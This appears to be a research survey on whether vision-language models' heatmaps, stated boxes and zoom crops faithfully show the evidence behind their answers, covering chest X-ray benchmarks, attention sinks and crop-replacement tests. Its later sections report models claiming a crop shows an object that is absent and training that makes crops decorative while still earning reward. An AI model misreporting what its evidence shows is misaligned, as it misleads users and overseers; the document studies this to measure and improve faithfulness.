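On some benchmarks, models can often answer correctly without seeing the image. *MMGist* (2026) gave language models only the text of each question, and they answered 66.7% of questions correctly on AI2D, a benchmark of diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. Guessing among the answer options accounts for some of this, but the models also got answers from the questions' wording and from general knowledge.

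*MIRAGE* (2026) ran a similar test on leading models, which sometimes described an image they hadn't received and reasoned from the description. Without the images, every model kept more than half of its accuracy on every benchmark, so a model that scored 80% with images would have scored more than 40% without them.

Other benchmarks use questions that models can rarely answer without the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), open models answered 40% to 69% of the basic questions correctly with the image, but only 5% to 9% without it. A question about a value in a chart with invented data should also be hard to answer without the image, since the model has no other way to know the value. A famous published chart is riskier because the model may already know its values. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy also repeated their comparison using only answers that depended on the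 video and got much the same results, so the weak effect on NExT-QA wasn't just due to questions that models could answer without watching.

### How MedGround-Bench tests highlighting methods

In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) used edited images to compare 11 existing ways of highlighting evidence. They chose chest X-rays because experts had already marked findings on them and an editing model, RadEdit, can alter a selected part of an X-ray. Their benchmark, MedGround-Bench, uses X-rays from three collections, ImaGenome, VinDR-CXR and PadChest-GR. Each question asks whether there is evidence of a particular finding, and an expert's box shows where that finding is.

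The researchers filtered the questions separately for six open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, in three steps.

1. The model must answer the original question correctly.
2. RadEdit removes the finding from the marked region, and the model's answer must change.
3. RadEdit edits everything outside the marked region, and the answer must stay the same. The researchers do this twice, telling RadEdit to show no sign of the particular finding or no abnormality at all.

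The second step tests whether the region is necessary, and the third controls for the effects of editing. Together they check whether the region inside an expert's box affects the model's output, which comparing a highlight with the box does not do.

The filter kept 3,940 cases, about 5% of all combinations of the 6,170 questions, six models and two ways of answering. The models answered directly in 1,880 of these cases and reasoned first in 2,060. When answering directly, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 75.3% of the questions wrong. Another 22.4% of its answers were correct but failed a later step, and only 2.3% passed all three steps. For Lingshu-7B, a version of the same model with medical training, 4.9% passed.

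A model can pass the first step by always answering yes, because the questions only concern findings that experts had marked as present. When Gemma3-4B reasoned first, it answered 92% of the ImaGenome questions correctly, but fewer than 5% passed the whole filter. A model that says yes to almost everything would produce this pattern, and no highlighted region could explain its answers.

### How the methods ranked

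The table shows the average IoU between each method's highlight and the marked region when models answered directly. For heatmaps, software drew boxes around the strongest areas.

| Method | How it finds a region | ImaGenome | VinDR-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedFocus | Masks anatomical regions | 54.28% | 14.86% | 33.02% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | Attention and gradients | 39.24% | 7.73% | 22.73% |
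| Prompting with MedSAM | Model names a region, MedSAM draws it | 37.62% | 8.33% | 21.76% |
| GradCAM | Gradients | 34.47% | 8.53% | 20.33% |
| GradCAM++ | Gradients | 30.54% | 7.40% | 18.28% |
| Occlusion | Masks small squares in turn | 22.16% | 13.62% | 20.56% |
| RISE | Masks random sets of squares | 19.17% | 10.14% | 16.80% |
| Attention head | Attention in one selected head | 15.87% | 6.93% | 14.33% |
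| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | 11.71% | 9.38% | 13.06% |
| Prompting | Model writes a stated box | 8.24% | 2.45% | 7.55% |
| LRP | Traces relevance back through the model | 5.67% | 1.93% | 4.12% |
| Attention rollout | Combines attention across layers | 2.70% | 0.70% | 2.77% |

Gradient-weighted attention came second on ImaGenome partly because its boxes were so large that they covered almost all of each marked region. The ranking also depends on how software turns heatmaps into boxes. The standard procedure kept only the strongest tenth of each map's non-zero values. When Xiong and colleagues tuned this cutoff for each model, the average IoU across the three collections rose from 13% to 26% for Integrated Gradients and from 20% to 26% for occlusion. MedFocus, which needs no cutoff, averaged 38%.

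The low score for prompting largely reflects the difficulty of writing coordinates. On ImaGenome, models reached only 8.24% when they wrote box coordinates, but 37.62% when they named the region in words and MedSAM, a tool for outlining structures in medical images, drew it. The models could often indicate roughly the right area, so the 8.24% score is a poor measure of whether they knew where their evidence was. The higher score doesn't show that their descriptions were faithful either, because a model may just name the place where the finding usually occurs.

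### MedFocus

MedFocus is Xiong and colleagues' own method. It starts with a normal X-ray on which 11 anatomical regions are marked, such as each lung and the outline of the heart. Software maps these regions onto the new X-ray, allowing for changes caused by disease, and MedSAM refines their outlines. MedFocus then blacks out a box around each region in turn and calculates

drop for a region = sum over answer tokens of max(0, log-probability with the full image − log-probability with the region masked)

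Suppose the answer is the single token "yes", and masking the left lung lowers its probability from 0.9 to 0.3. The drop in log probability is ln 3, or about 1.1. MedFocus also tests pairs, such as both lungs together, and highlights the region or pair whose masking causes the largest drop. If no mask lowers the answer's probability below three quarters of its original value, MedFocus returns the whole image.

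Xiong and colleagues masked the region that MedFocus chose, which lowered the average probability of the original answer to 0.22. As a control, they masked a box of the same size elsewhere, which lowered it only to 0.57. This is good evidence that the chosen regions affect the answers, and it doesn't depend on where the experts drew their boxes.

The 54.28% on ImaGenome needs more caution because MedFocus chooses among ImaGenome's own 11 regions, and the annotations it has to match refer to those same regions. Occlusion has to build a lung from small squares. On VinDR-CXR, MedFocus led occlusion by only about 1 point. But it led the next best method by 10 points on PadChest-GR, so the shared regions don't explain all of its success.

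### What MedGround-Bench leaves open

The filter relies heavily on RadEdit. If RadEdit doesn't fully remove a finding, a model that uses the right region should still answer yes, but the benchmark will classify its answer as ungrounded. If RadEdit leaves visible traces, those may change the answer. The background edits help rule this out, but they cover a different area and may leave different traces. The 2.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is therefore the share of questions that passed this test, and the share of answers that depended on the marked region could be higher or lower.

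When Ding and colleagues swapped one image editor for another, the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash changed by only 0.01, compared with 0.06 to 0.08 when they replaced the language model that chose what to edit and judged the answers. Their software checked that each edit changed at least 10% of the pixels in the target region and less than 30% of those outside it. On a chart, the 30% limit would leave room for changes to the axis. These results come from photographs, and Xiong and colleagues used only one editor to build their benchmark.

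The filter also excludes some answers that do come from the image. To recognize an enlarged heart, for example, a model might compare the width of the heart with that of the chest. Part of this evidence lies outside a box around the heart, so editing the background could change the answer, and the filter would then drop the case. It can also drop cases where signs of a disease appear both inside and outside the marked region, because removing those inside may not change the answer. And because the first step removes all wrong answers, the benchmark can't measure how well the methods work on them, which is where a reader most needs to find an error.

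In the cases that remain after filtering, the model needed the region that experts marked. A highlight that misses this region entirely has missed something necessary, so these cases are useful for catching bad methods. But a method that ignored the model and only predicted where an expert would draw a box could also get an excellent score. Plausible highlights and faithful ones are hard to tell apart here because the filter kept only cases in which they should coincide.

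Xiong and colleagues partly address this by also applying MedFocus to the excluded cases. Its highlights matched the experts' boxes less well on those cases, and it more often found no region that mattered. A method that only imitated experts wouldn't depend on the model's behaviour in this way.

IoU can also give a low score to a highlight that covers only the part of the marked region the model needed. RadEdit alters the whole marked region, so the test doesn't show which part that was. On ImaGenome, 60% of the area that occlusion highlighted lay inside the marked region, but the highlight covered only 37% of that region. Some of the area it left out may have had no effect on the answer, just as the body of a bar in a chart can matter less than its top.

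### When the system finds other evidence

Masking is harder to interpret when a system can respond by looking elsewhere. In *Look at Where You Think*, Qwen3.5-4B wrote an average of 9,251 tokens when its evidence was masked and 5,784 otherwise, which suggests that it kept searching. If the search succeeds, the answer stays the same even though the model used the region when it was visible.

*Learning to Seek Evidence* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a masking test on a system for diagnosing chest X-rays. The system's main component, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, estimates the probability of a finding and can call a separate tool for more evidence. The tool can make a heatmap, select a region around its peak and return a score. Masking regions that people had marked lowered the tool's score by 0.133, compared with 0.084 for random regions. Masking the region the tool had selected didn't lower the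 score.

Huang and colleagues explain that the tool moved to the next-highest peak and returned nearly the same score. That is plausible, but it doesn't obviously explain why random masks also had no effect in this comparison, when they had lowered the score in the other one. Another possibility is that there was often no region to mask, because the tool can also score the whole image without selecting one.

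Huang and colleagues then tested the whole system on 77 cases in which it had adopted the evidence. They masked the region it had used and measured its Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth (1 if the finding is present and 0 if it isn't). The score worsened, rising from 0.441 to 0.470, and they conclude that the evidence was a cause of the system's decisions.

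Testing the evidence a system adopted is sensible, but this result is weak. Huang and colleagues report no random-mask control, even though random masks accounted for more than half of the drop in their earlier test with human-marked regions. The version they tested also took its evidence score from a source they describe elsewhere as non-visual, so it's unclear how masking the region would have affected that score. The predictions were also poor to begin with, since giving every finding a probability of 50% would have produced a better Brier score (0.25).

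## Why are some highlighted regions broad, or the same for every question?

Broad highlights and highlights that stay the same for every question are separate failures with different causes. Suppose someone asks for the value of the leftmost bar on a chart, and then the rightmost. A highlight that covers the left half of the chart for the first question and the right half for the second is broad, but it changes with the question. A small highlight that stays on the same blank corner does not depend on the question, and making the heatmap narrower would not fix that.

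### Image tokens that always draw attention

In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined which parts of a photograph LLaVA-1.5-7B attends to as it processes each word. Image tokens at certain positions received high attention whether the word was "knife" or "cup", though they had nothing to do with either object. The researchers call these tokens *visual attention sinks*.

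Because the positions didn't depend on the word, they looked for a cause in the tokens themselves. In the sinks' internal vectors, a few of the thousands of numbers were extremely large. For LLaVA-1.5-7B they are the numbers at positions 1415 and 2533, which are also extreme in the start-of-sequence token, a marker without content that language models attend to heavily. The test for a sink uses these positions:

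score of a token = largest absolute value at the sink positions / root mean square of all the token's values

A token with a score of at least 20 counts as a sink. If the root mean square is 0.5, for example, one of the two values must reach 10 or −10. When Kang and colleagues plotted this score against attention for 100 questions, the heavily attended tokens fell into two groups, one with low scores and one with high scores.

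Sinks contain little information about the particular image. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that they are already nearly identical across images (similarity above 0.95) when they enter the language model. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) notes that vision encoders have sinks too, but *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* found that the language model largely ignores those in the encoder.

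### Blocking the sinks and reusing their attention

Kang and colleagues tested whether LLaVA-1.5-7B used the sinks by blocking text tokens from attending to them. This had little effect on accuracy on POPE, a set of questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. Accuracy dropped significantly when they instead blocked attention to the same number of random image tokens. They note that forcing attention to zero puts the model in an unfamiliar state. They also drew new random tokens at every layer, so the two conditions differed in more than the type of token.

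A second measurement supports the same conclusion. A token's contribution depends on its attention weight multiplied by the content it passes on. Sinks contributed less than other image tokens despite their high weights. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.4 and content of size 0.1, while a token on the relevant object has a weight of 0.05 and content of size 2. The sink contributes 0.04 and the other token 0.1, but a heatmap of attention weights would show the sink as eight times as important.

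Kang and colleagues then redistributed 60% of the sinks' attention to the other image tokens, in proportion to the attention each already received. They did this only in attention heads that focused mainly on image tokens other than sinks. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 53.7% on VizWiz and from 62.0% to 63.5% on GQA, two sets of questions about photographs. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, accuracy rose only from 58.2% to 58.6%.

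Editing every head left the model unable to produce answers, so many heads seem to depend on the sinks even though the sinks contribute little content. One plausible reason is that attention weights must add up to one. When nothing in the image is relevant to a head, its attention still has to go somewhere, and it can go to a sink with little effect.

### Sinks in newer models

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, looked for sinks in ten newer models, using photographs from V\* Bench. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the object the question asked about and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly over the image. The table shows the share of attention to the image that went to sinks, at the layer where that share was highest.

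| Model | Underlying language model | Share of image attention on sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | Mistral | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3 | 66% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4 | 63% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3 | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3 | 12% |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5 | 2% |

The two InternVL models have the same vision encoder, so the difference between them probably comes from the language model. Sinks received at most 12% of the attention in three of the ten models, so they don't spoil every attention map.

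Large internal values are also an unreliable sign of a sink in newer models. A test based on the size of a token's internal vector worked well for some model families, but in one model it did worse than guessing (an AUROC of 0.25). To assign attention, a model compares a *query* vector from one token with a *key* vector from each of the others, and closer matches get more weight. Zhang and colleagues found that the sinks' keys pointed in nearly the same direction as the key of the *text sink*, the text token that receives the most attention. A test based on this similarity had an AUROC of at least 0.99 in all seven models with substantial sinks. When the researchers gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, those tokens received 91% to 97% of the attention to the image.

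They then edited the sinks' keys to remove the match. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the most-attended image token was never on the object in question before the edit and was on it in 47% of cases afterward, yet the model's answers agreed with its original ones 99% of the time. In InternVL3.5-8B, the share rose from 0% to 72%, with 94% agreement. A heatmap that is brightest on a blank wall is therefore poor evidence that the model missed the object.

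The freed attention went back to the text sink rather than to the object. When Zhang and colleagues forced it onto the image, attention to the object rose up to 2.6-fold, but accuracy didn't improve. This makes it less likely that sinks harm answers by using up attention the image needs. Kang and colleagues did get better answers by redistributing attention, but they used older models and edited only selected heads.

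Gemma-4 is an exception. Most of its layers attend only to nearby tokens, so the question's tokens often can't attend to the text sink, and a few image tokens act as sinks instead. Unlike other sinks, these pass on a normal amount of content and dominate the attention output in their layers. Deleting fixed bright spots from a heatmap as noise is reasonable for Qwen3-VL-8B, but in Gemma-4 it would hide something the model uses.

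These experiments mainly used photographs, so they leave open how much attention sinks take on charts.

### Fixed regions that look sensible

Sinks often look like noise because they tend to fall on the background. It is harder to notice that a region doesn't depend on the question when it covers parts of the chart that people would look at. Dong and Crisan observed that ChartGemma's start-of-sequence token attends to a chart's axes and text, and faintly to its marks, such as the shape of a line. They consider the axes a logical place to start reading a chart.

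This token's map shows where the token attends rather than what attends to it, so it isn't an attention sink. Dong and Crisan compared the map across chart types but not across questions about one chart, so they can't tell whether it changes with the question. If it doesn't, the map could easily mislead a reader, because a highlight on the axes looks appropriate for almost any question about a value.

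### Asking another question about the same figure

A simple way to detect a fixed region is to keep the figure the same and change the question. Song and Yoo (2026) did this in *SAGE* with a photograph that contained a menu board and a clock. They asked the model for the price of an espresso, the current time and a description of the scene. In the model's early and final layers, attention stayed on nearly the same spots for all three prompts. In the middle layers, it moved to the menu board for the price and the clock for the time, and spread out for the description.

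To measure this, they took the 5% of image tokens with the most attention for each prompt and calculated the IoU between these sets. (Two random sets of this size would have an IoU of about 3%.) The sets overlapped heavily in early and late layers and less in the middle. A heatmap that combines all layers can therefore look almost the same for every question, even though some layers respond to the question. Comparing the attention for a question with the attention for a generic prompt, as *MLLMs Know Where to Look* does, can remove much of the fixed part.

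The same check works for stated boxes and crops, and a reader can do it without access to the model's internals. The two questions should need evidence in different places, such as bars at opposite ends of a chart. If each highlight covers 2,000 pixels and they share 1,800, the IoU is 1,800 / 2,200, or 82%, so the highlight has hardly changed between questions.

A highlight that changes with the question may still be unfaithful. Song and Yoo also tried to improve models' answers by steering their attention towards regions chosen by three separate vision models. One of these, CLIP, compares each part of the image with the question, so its regions change with the question, but they aren't based on how the VLM reaches its answer. The other two don't receive the question, so they choose the same region of an image for every question.

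### Highlights that cover almost everything

The chest X-ray results from Xiong and colleagues show how very broad highlights affect a score, in the row for gradient-weighted attention when the six open models answered directly.

| X-ray collection | Cases | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImaGenome | 804 | 99.90% | 39.25% | 39.24% |
| PadChest-GR | 643 | 100.00% | 22.73% | 22.73% |
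| VinDR-CXR | 433 | 100.00% | 7.73% | 7.73% |

Precision and IoU are almost identical in each row. If the highlight H contains the whole annotated region A, their shared area is A and their combined area is H. So

precision = area of A / area of H = IoU

At full recall, IoU is the share of the highlight that the finding fills. On VinDR-CXR, more than 92% of the average highlight lay outside the finding. IoU was five times as high on ImaGenome because findings there filled more of the highlight, which doesn't show that the method located them any better. A method that drew the same huge box on every X-ray could produce similar numbers, so these results can't show whether the highlights depended on the question.

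Some of the breadth may come from the software that turns heatmaps into boxes. It keeps only the strongest tenth of a map's values, groups neighbouring pixels that remain into patches, and discards patches smaller than 16 pixels. It draws the tightest upright rectangle around each remaining patch and keeps up to ten rectangles with the highest average values. A rectangle can be much larger than the patch inside it. For example, on an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, a diagonal streak two pixels wide that crosses 100 rows and 100 columns contains about 200 pixels, but the rectangle around it covers 10,000, about a fifth of the image.

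The way Xiong and colleagues chose layers could also favour broad highlights. For gradient-weighted attention, they used the layer with the highest average IoU on 144 separate questions. A box around nearly everything always scores above zero on this measure, even on questions where a small box would be in the wrong place and score zero.

Tuning the cutoff had a similar effect on the other heatmaps. For Integrated Gradients, it raised recall from 22% to 76% and lowered precision from 37% to 35%. After tuning, Integrated Gradients and occlusion had about the same average IoU across these cases as gradient-weighted attention, which had near-total recall and an IoU of about 26%. The tuned heatmaps therefore matched the expert boxes no better than highlights that covered almost everything.

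### When a broad region is right

Some chart questions require looking at a broad region. To find the highest of twelve bars, a reader has to compare all of them, even though a person asked to mark the evidence might box only the tallest. Masking is a poor test here because hiding a short bar doesn't change the answer. Redrawing the chart with that bar as the tallest would change the answer, which shows that its height matters.

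A trend also involves many marks. When asked about the relationship between height and weight in a scatter plot, ChartGemma correctly identified a positive correlation, and its heatmap appeared to trace a line through the points, although the plot contained no such line. Dong and Crisan treat this as a sign of spatial reasoning. One example can't establish that, but highlighting a single point would clearly have been a worse way to show the evidence for a correlation.

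Even reading a single value can require several parts of a figure, such as a bar, the axis and the legend. A map that shows values as colours is unreadable without its colour scale. On one such map, ChartGemma's heatmap highlighted the legend.

A single rectangle around evidence in several places also includes everything between those places. Suppose a chart 100 pixels wide has a bar 10 pixels wide and 40 tall near the right edge, and axis labels in a strip 8 pixels wide at the left edge. The bar and the matching part of the axis cover 720 pixels. A rectangle around both, 90 pixels wide and 40 tall, covers 3,600 pixels, so 80% of it is irrelevant. Two separate boxes would mark the same evidence without the space between.

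### Larger and tighter crops

*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Li and colleagues, January 2026) suggests that some extra space around the evidence does little harm. This benchmark tests models that zoom in while reasoning, using 200 questions about detailed images of shops, streets, industrial sites and daily life. Half the questions require only recognizing a detail (perception), and the other half also require reasoning about it. The evidence fills less than 1% of the image on average.

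| Model | Correct, perception | Correct, reasoning | Crop matches evidence, perception | Crop matches evidence, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 81% | 74% | 75% | 68% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74% | 71% | 73% | 67% |
| Mini-o3 | 73% | 58% | 78% | 78% |
| DeepEyes | 79% | 60% | 44% | 40% |

The Qwen3-VL models tended to make large crops that contained all the evidence, while DeepEyes often made tighter ones. Both Qwen3-VL models did clearly better than DeepEyes on the reasoning questions. Li and colleagues conclude that a tight crop doesn't guarantee better reasoning, and that training models too hard to produce tight boxes may be counterproductive because such boxes can leave out useful context.

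The conclusion is reasonable, but the models differ in much more than the size of their crops. Mini-o3 also made large crops, and it answered slightly fewer reasoning questions correctly than DeepEyes. DeepEyes beat Qwen3-VL-8B on the perception questions. A better test would give one model crops of different sizes around the same evidence.

The scoring also favours large crops. A crop matches if it covers more than half of the evidence, or if the evidence fills more than half of the crop. A crop of the entire image therefore always passes, even though the model hasn't zoomed in on anything. This matters because training can make crops grow towards the full image.

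### Comparing a highlight with simple boxes

One way to check whether a highlighting method adds anything is to compare it with two simple boxes, one around the whole figure and one always in its centre. The table gives the boxes' IoU for two invented questions about a chart of 100 by 100 pixels. The first question is about a 400-pixel bar near the left edge, and the second is about a trend across a central plot area of 5,600 pixels. The central box measures 50 by 50 pixels and doesn't touch the bar.

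| Highlight | Value of the bar | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Whole figure | 4% | 56% |
| Fixed central box | 0% | 45% |

For a method, a score of 30% on the bar would be more impressive than 50% on trend questions like this one. A box around the whole figure would score above 50% on the trend questions, but both simple boxes would score far below 30% on the bar.

Even without annotated regions, a reader can compare the highlights with two boxes, one covering the whole figure and one covering its centre. If a model marks nearly the whole figure when asked for one printed value, the highlight doesn't help the reader find that value. If it marks the centre when the question is about a bar at the edge, it may be marking the centre by default. A second question about the opposite edge would help to confirm this.

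## Does the crop a model zooms into affect its answer?

Several models that zoom in while reasoning give nearly the same answers when researchers replace their crops with unrelated parts of the image. This happens even though the model receives the crop as new input before it answers, which seems to make a crop more likely to be faithful than a stated box or a heatmap.

### How a model zooms in

Suppose someone asks about the colour of a cyclist's helmet in a large street photograph. The model writes a thought about where the cyclist is, then a request to the zoom tool with the coordinates of a box. The tool returns the enlarged region, which takes up more tokens than it did in the full photograph. The model can then answer or request another crop, so a response alternates between text and images:

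text 1, crop 1, text 2, crop 2, …, answer

DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner are open models with about 7 billion parameters that learned to zoom through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses to each question and those with higher rewards become more likely. The reward for both models depends on a correct answer and a valid format and encourages use of the zoom tool, but it does not depend on what the crop shows.

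### Replacing the crops

In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, first posted in October 2025, Liu and colleagues tested whether the crops in a model's finished responses affected its answers. They kept the text of each response but replaced its crops with misplaced ones, randomly moving and resizing each box until its overlap (IoU) with the original was below 0.1. They then had the model answer again. In a second test, they kept the crops and had GPT-4o insert an error in the text.

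The table shows the results on V\* Bench. The last row is a model that Liu and colleagues trained themselves.

| Model | Change in accuracy, crops replaced | Change in accuracy, errors in text | Relevance of crops | Sufficiency of crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −1.05 points | −13.09 points | 50.0% | 59.4% |
| Pixel Reasoner | −1.64 points | −8.20 points | 26.2% | 41.0% |
| Liu and colleagues' model | −3.66 points | −17.80 points | 61.3% | 75.9% |

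V\* Bench has only 191 questions, so the drop for DeepEyes is a net loss of two correct answers. Neither its drop nor Pixel Reasoner's is statistically significant. Replacing the crops with random noise, or masking the target inside them, also changed accuracy by about a point or less.

The comparison with text is somewhat uneven. GPT-4o had to change the text so that it consistently supported one of the wrong options, for example by turning a red helmet blue, which comes close to telling the model a wrong answer. A misplaced crop usually shows something irrelevant and doesn't support any option. A fairer comparison would use a crop in which the helmet is blue.

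The last two columns describe the crops. *Relevance* is the share of responses in which GPT-4o judged that the crops supported the model's answer. Sufficiency, as before, is the share in which GPT-4o could answer the question correctly from the crops alone. DeepEyes answered 89.0% of the questions correctly, so many of its correct answers came with crops that weren't enough for GPT-4o to answer correctly.

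Sufficiency was much lower for questions about how two objects relate. DeepEyes scored 85% on questions about one object and 19% on questions about two. Its crops covered less than 1% of the photograph on average, so one crop would rarely include both objects.

### Rewarding small crops that contain the evidence

Liu and colleagues blame the training reward, which encourages models to make crops but not to make useful ones. They added a term for crops that are both sufficient and small:

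reward = correct answer + valid format + 0.5 × S × M

S is 1 if another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, can answer correctly from the crops alone, and 0 if it can't. M compares the size of the crops with those in other responses to the same question:

M = average number of crop tokens per response / number of crop tokens in this response

The researchers cap M at 2. If the responses to a question average 400 crop tokens, a response with sufficient crops earns an extra 0.5 for using 400 tokens, 1 for using 200, and 0.25 for using 800. A response with insufficient crops earns nothing extra, however small the crops are.

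Without M, a model can satisfy the sufficiency test by cropping almost everything. When Liu and colleagues left M out, the model typically requested nearly the whole photograph twice, whereas its crops covered about 4% of it with M. GPT-4o could answer only 58% of the questions from the nearly full-sized crops, even though they contained almost all the evidence. A low sufficiency score can therefore also mean that the details were too small for GPT-4o to make out.

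Training with the full reward produced the model in the last row of the table. Its crops were better, and replacing them with misplaced ones now caused a statistically significant drop in accuracy on V\*. Replacing them with noise or masking them lowered accuracy by 3.14 and 2.62 points, but neither drop was significant. On HR-Bench, a set of very high-resolution images, replacing the crops lowered overall accuracy by 0.63 points at 4K and 1.66 points at 8K. These overall drops were not significant, but the drops on questions about a single object were.

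Planted errors in the text also had a larger effect after training. For both Pixel Reasoner and the new model, replacing the crops had about a fifth of the effect of changing the text, so the ratio of the two effects hardly changed. One likely reason is that the reward depends on whether *another* model could answer from the crops. A model can earn it by making good crops while still answering from the full photograph.

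### The full image stays in view

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the visual evidence in their reasoning. Their experiments support the narrower conclusion that a crop was unnecessary if replacing it leaves the answer unchanged. The full image remains in the sequence when the model answers, so if DeepEyes can make out the cyclist's helmet there, replacing the crop with an enlarged picture of a lamp post won't necessarily change its answer. The original crop may still have been in the right place. If the model read the helmet from the full photograph, a box around the helmet would correctly show where the answer came from, even though enlarging that region contributed nothing.

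The annotation instructions in *R²* (2026) separate whether a crop is necessary from whether it points at the correct region. Annotators have to compare each crop with what a careful reader could see in the original image and any earlier crops.

The objection also applies to charts. *CURV* (2026), a method for chart questions, gives the model enlarged regions alongside the full chart. One could test such a system with a crop from a counterfactual chart, in which a bar stands at 61 instead of 38, while leaving the original chart in view. An answer of 61 would show that the model used the crop, and 38 would suggest that it relied on the full chart. (Another approach is to build a system whose answering stage can't see the full image.)

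### Some models depend heavily on their crops

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, replaced crops in six open models during reasoning. Each time a model requested a region, it received a crop of the same shape from a random place in the image. Because the replacement happens before the model writes its later text, that text can't carry information from the original crop, as it can when finished responses are edited. The model can also react to the wrong crop.

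The table shows accuracy on V\* Bench. For the last column, the researchers told models to answer immediately once they had used up their 12 tool calls.

| Model | No tool | Requested crops | Random crops | Random crops, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | not tested |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | not tested |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | not tested |
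| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 69.6% |

DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner again answered about as well with the wrong crops. Thyme averaged only 0.1 tool calls per question, so its result is weak evidence either way. The other three models did far worse with random crops. They often detected that a crop didn't match their request, tried again, and received another random one. Mini-o3 reached the limit on 85% of questions, often without answering.

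Forcing an answer recovered much of the Qwen models' accuracy, but Qwen3-VL-8B still reached only 73.0% with random crops, compared with 84.2% without the tool. If the random crops had only removed useful evidence, it should have done about as well as it did without the tool. The wrong crops, or the long string of failed attempts, must have also hurt its accuracy. The content of the crops clearly affects this model, but a large drop in accuracy overstates how much evidence it normally gets from them.

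Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of single crops in three of the models. Before and after each crop, they calculated how strongly the model preferred the correct option:

preference = probability of the correct option − probability of the most likely wrong option

They then compared how much the preference rose after the requested crop and after a random one. For DeepEyes, it rose by an average of 0.412 with the requested crop and 0.359 with a random crop, so most of the increase did not depend on what the crop showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the increases were 0.200 and 0.001, so nearly all of the increase came from the crop's content.

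This measure helps show when the full image was already enough. In 64% of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls, the preference was above 0.95 before the crop arrived, which left almost no room for improvement. In its other calls, the requested crop raised the preference by 0.55 more than a random crop did. Many of this model's crops were unnecessary, but it used them when it was unsure. For DeepEyes, the requested crop added only 0.10 more than a random one, even when the preference was lower. The full image can't have already settled those cases, so DeepEyes seems to make poor use of crops that could have helped.

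### False claims about what a crop shows

A model can also misdescribe a crop, whether or not it needed the crop. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on V\* Bench by replacing the first crop in each response with either a crop centred on the object in question or a random crop without it. A language model then judged whether the next piece of text said the object was visible.

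| Model | Claimed to see an absent object | Denied seeing a visible object | Recognition accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% | 50.0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% | 70.8% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% | 55.2% |
| FaithTwI | 2.2% | 8.7% | 94.5% |

DeepEyes answered that the object was present almost every time, so its recognition was no better than guessing. It gave the same answer for 98% of plain black images. CodeV, another model based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was rewarded in training for cropping the right region, but it answered that the object was absent from most crops that contained it. FaithTwI is Zhao and colleagues' own model.

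The objection about the full image doesn't apply to false claims about what the crop shows. DeepEyes can identify the colour of a helmet from the full photograph. But if the crop is a black rectangle, a statement in its output that the enlarged image confirms the colour is false, even if the colour is right and the crop was unnecessary.

When Wang and colleagues gave DeepEyes random noise instead of a crop of a glove, the model wrote that the glove "in the image" was indeed made of a flexible material. A reader would take this as a report of what the crop showed, because DeepEyes had just said it would zoom in to confirm the material. But "in the image" could also refer to the full photograph, and Zhao and colleagues' 98.8% may include similarly ambiguous statements. Simple judging errors are unlikely to explain the 98.8%, since human annotators agreed with the automatic judge on 95.6% of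 the replaced images they checked.

These tests show that a model's description of its crop can be unreliable, but they don't identify where its answer came from. DeepEyes may have read the glove from the full photograph, and CodeV often requested more crops after reporting that an object visible in the first one was missing. Human annotators found that CodeV usually zoomed again after a crop that missed the object, but it also reported many visible objects as missing, so these retries don't show that it had checked the crop.

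Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Illusion to Intention*, found that DeepEyes answered 89.1% of V\* questions correctly, although only 57% of its zooms were accurate. They responded with a training reward for crops that overlap with reference regions. Such a reward can improve localization accuracy, but CodeV shows that a model can learn where to crop without learning to recognize what the crop contains.

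### How training can make crops decorative

Zhao and colleagues first measured how the tool affected accuracy on V\* and HR-Bench. It raised the scores of DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and CodeV by at most 3.0 points and sometimes lowered them. DeepEyes and CodeV used the tool on at least 94% of questions, and Pixel Reasoner used it on 41% to 76%.

To see how this behaviour develops, they repeated DeepEyes' training and tested the model every ten steps. Its accuracy on V\* when reading the full photograph without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. Over the same period, among crops that did not contain the object, the share in which the model claimed to see it rose from 51.7% to 100%.

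They suggest that many training questions don't require zooming. If the model can answer from the full photograph, it earns the same reward whether it reads the crop or ignores it. As training improves its ability to answer directly, this becomes true of more questions, and the crops stop affecting its answers. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) supports part of this account. It attributes most of the improvement from this kind of training to what models can do without the tool.

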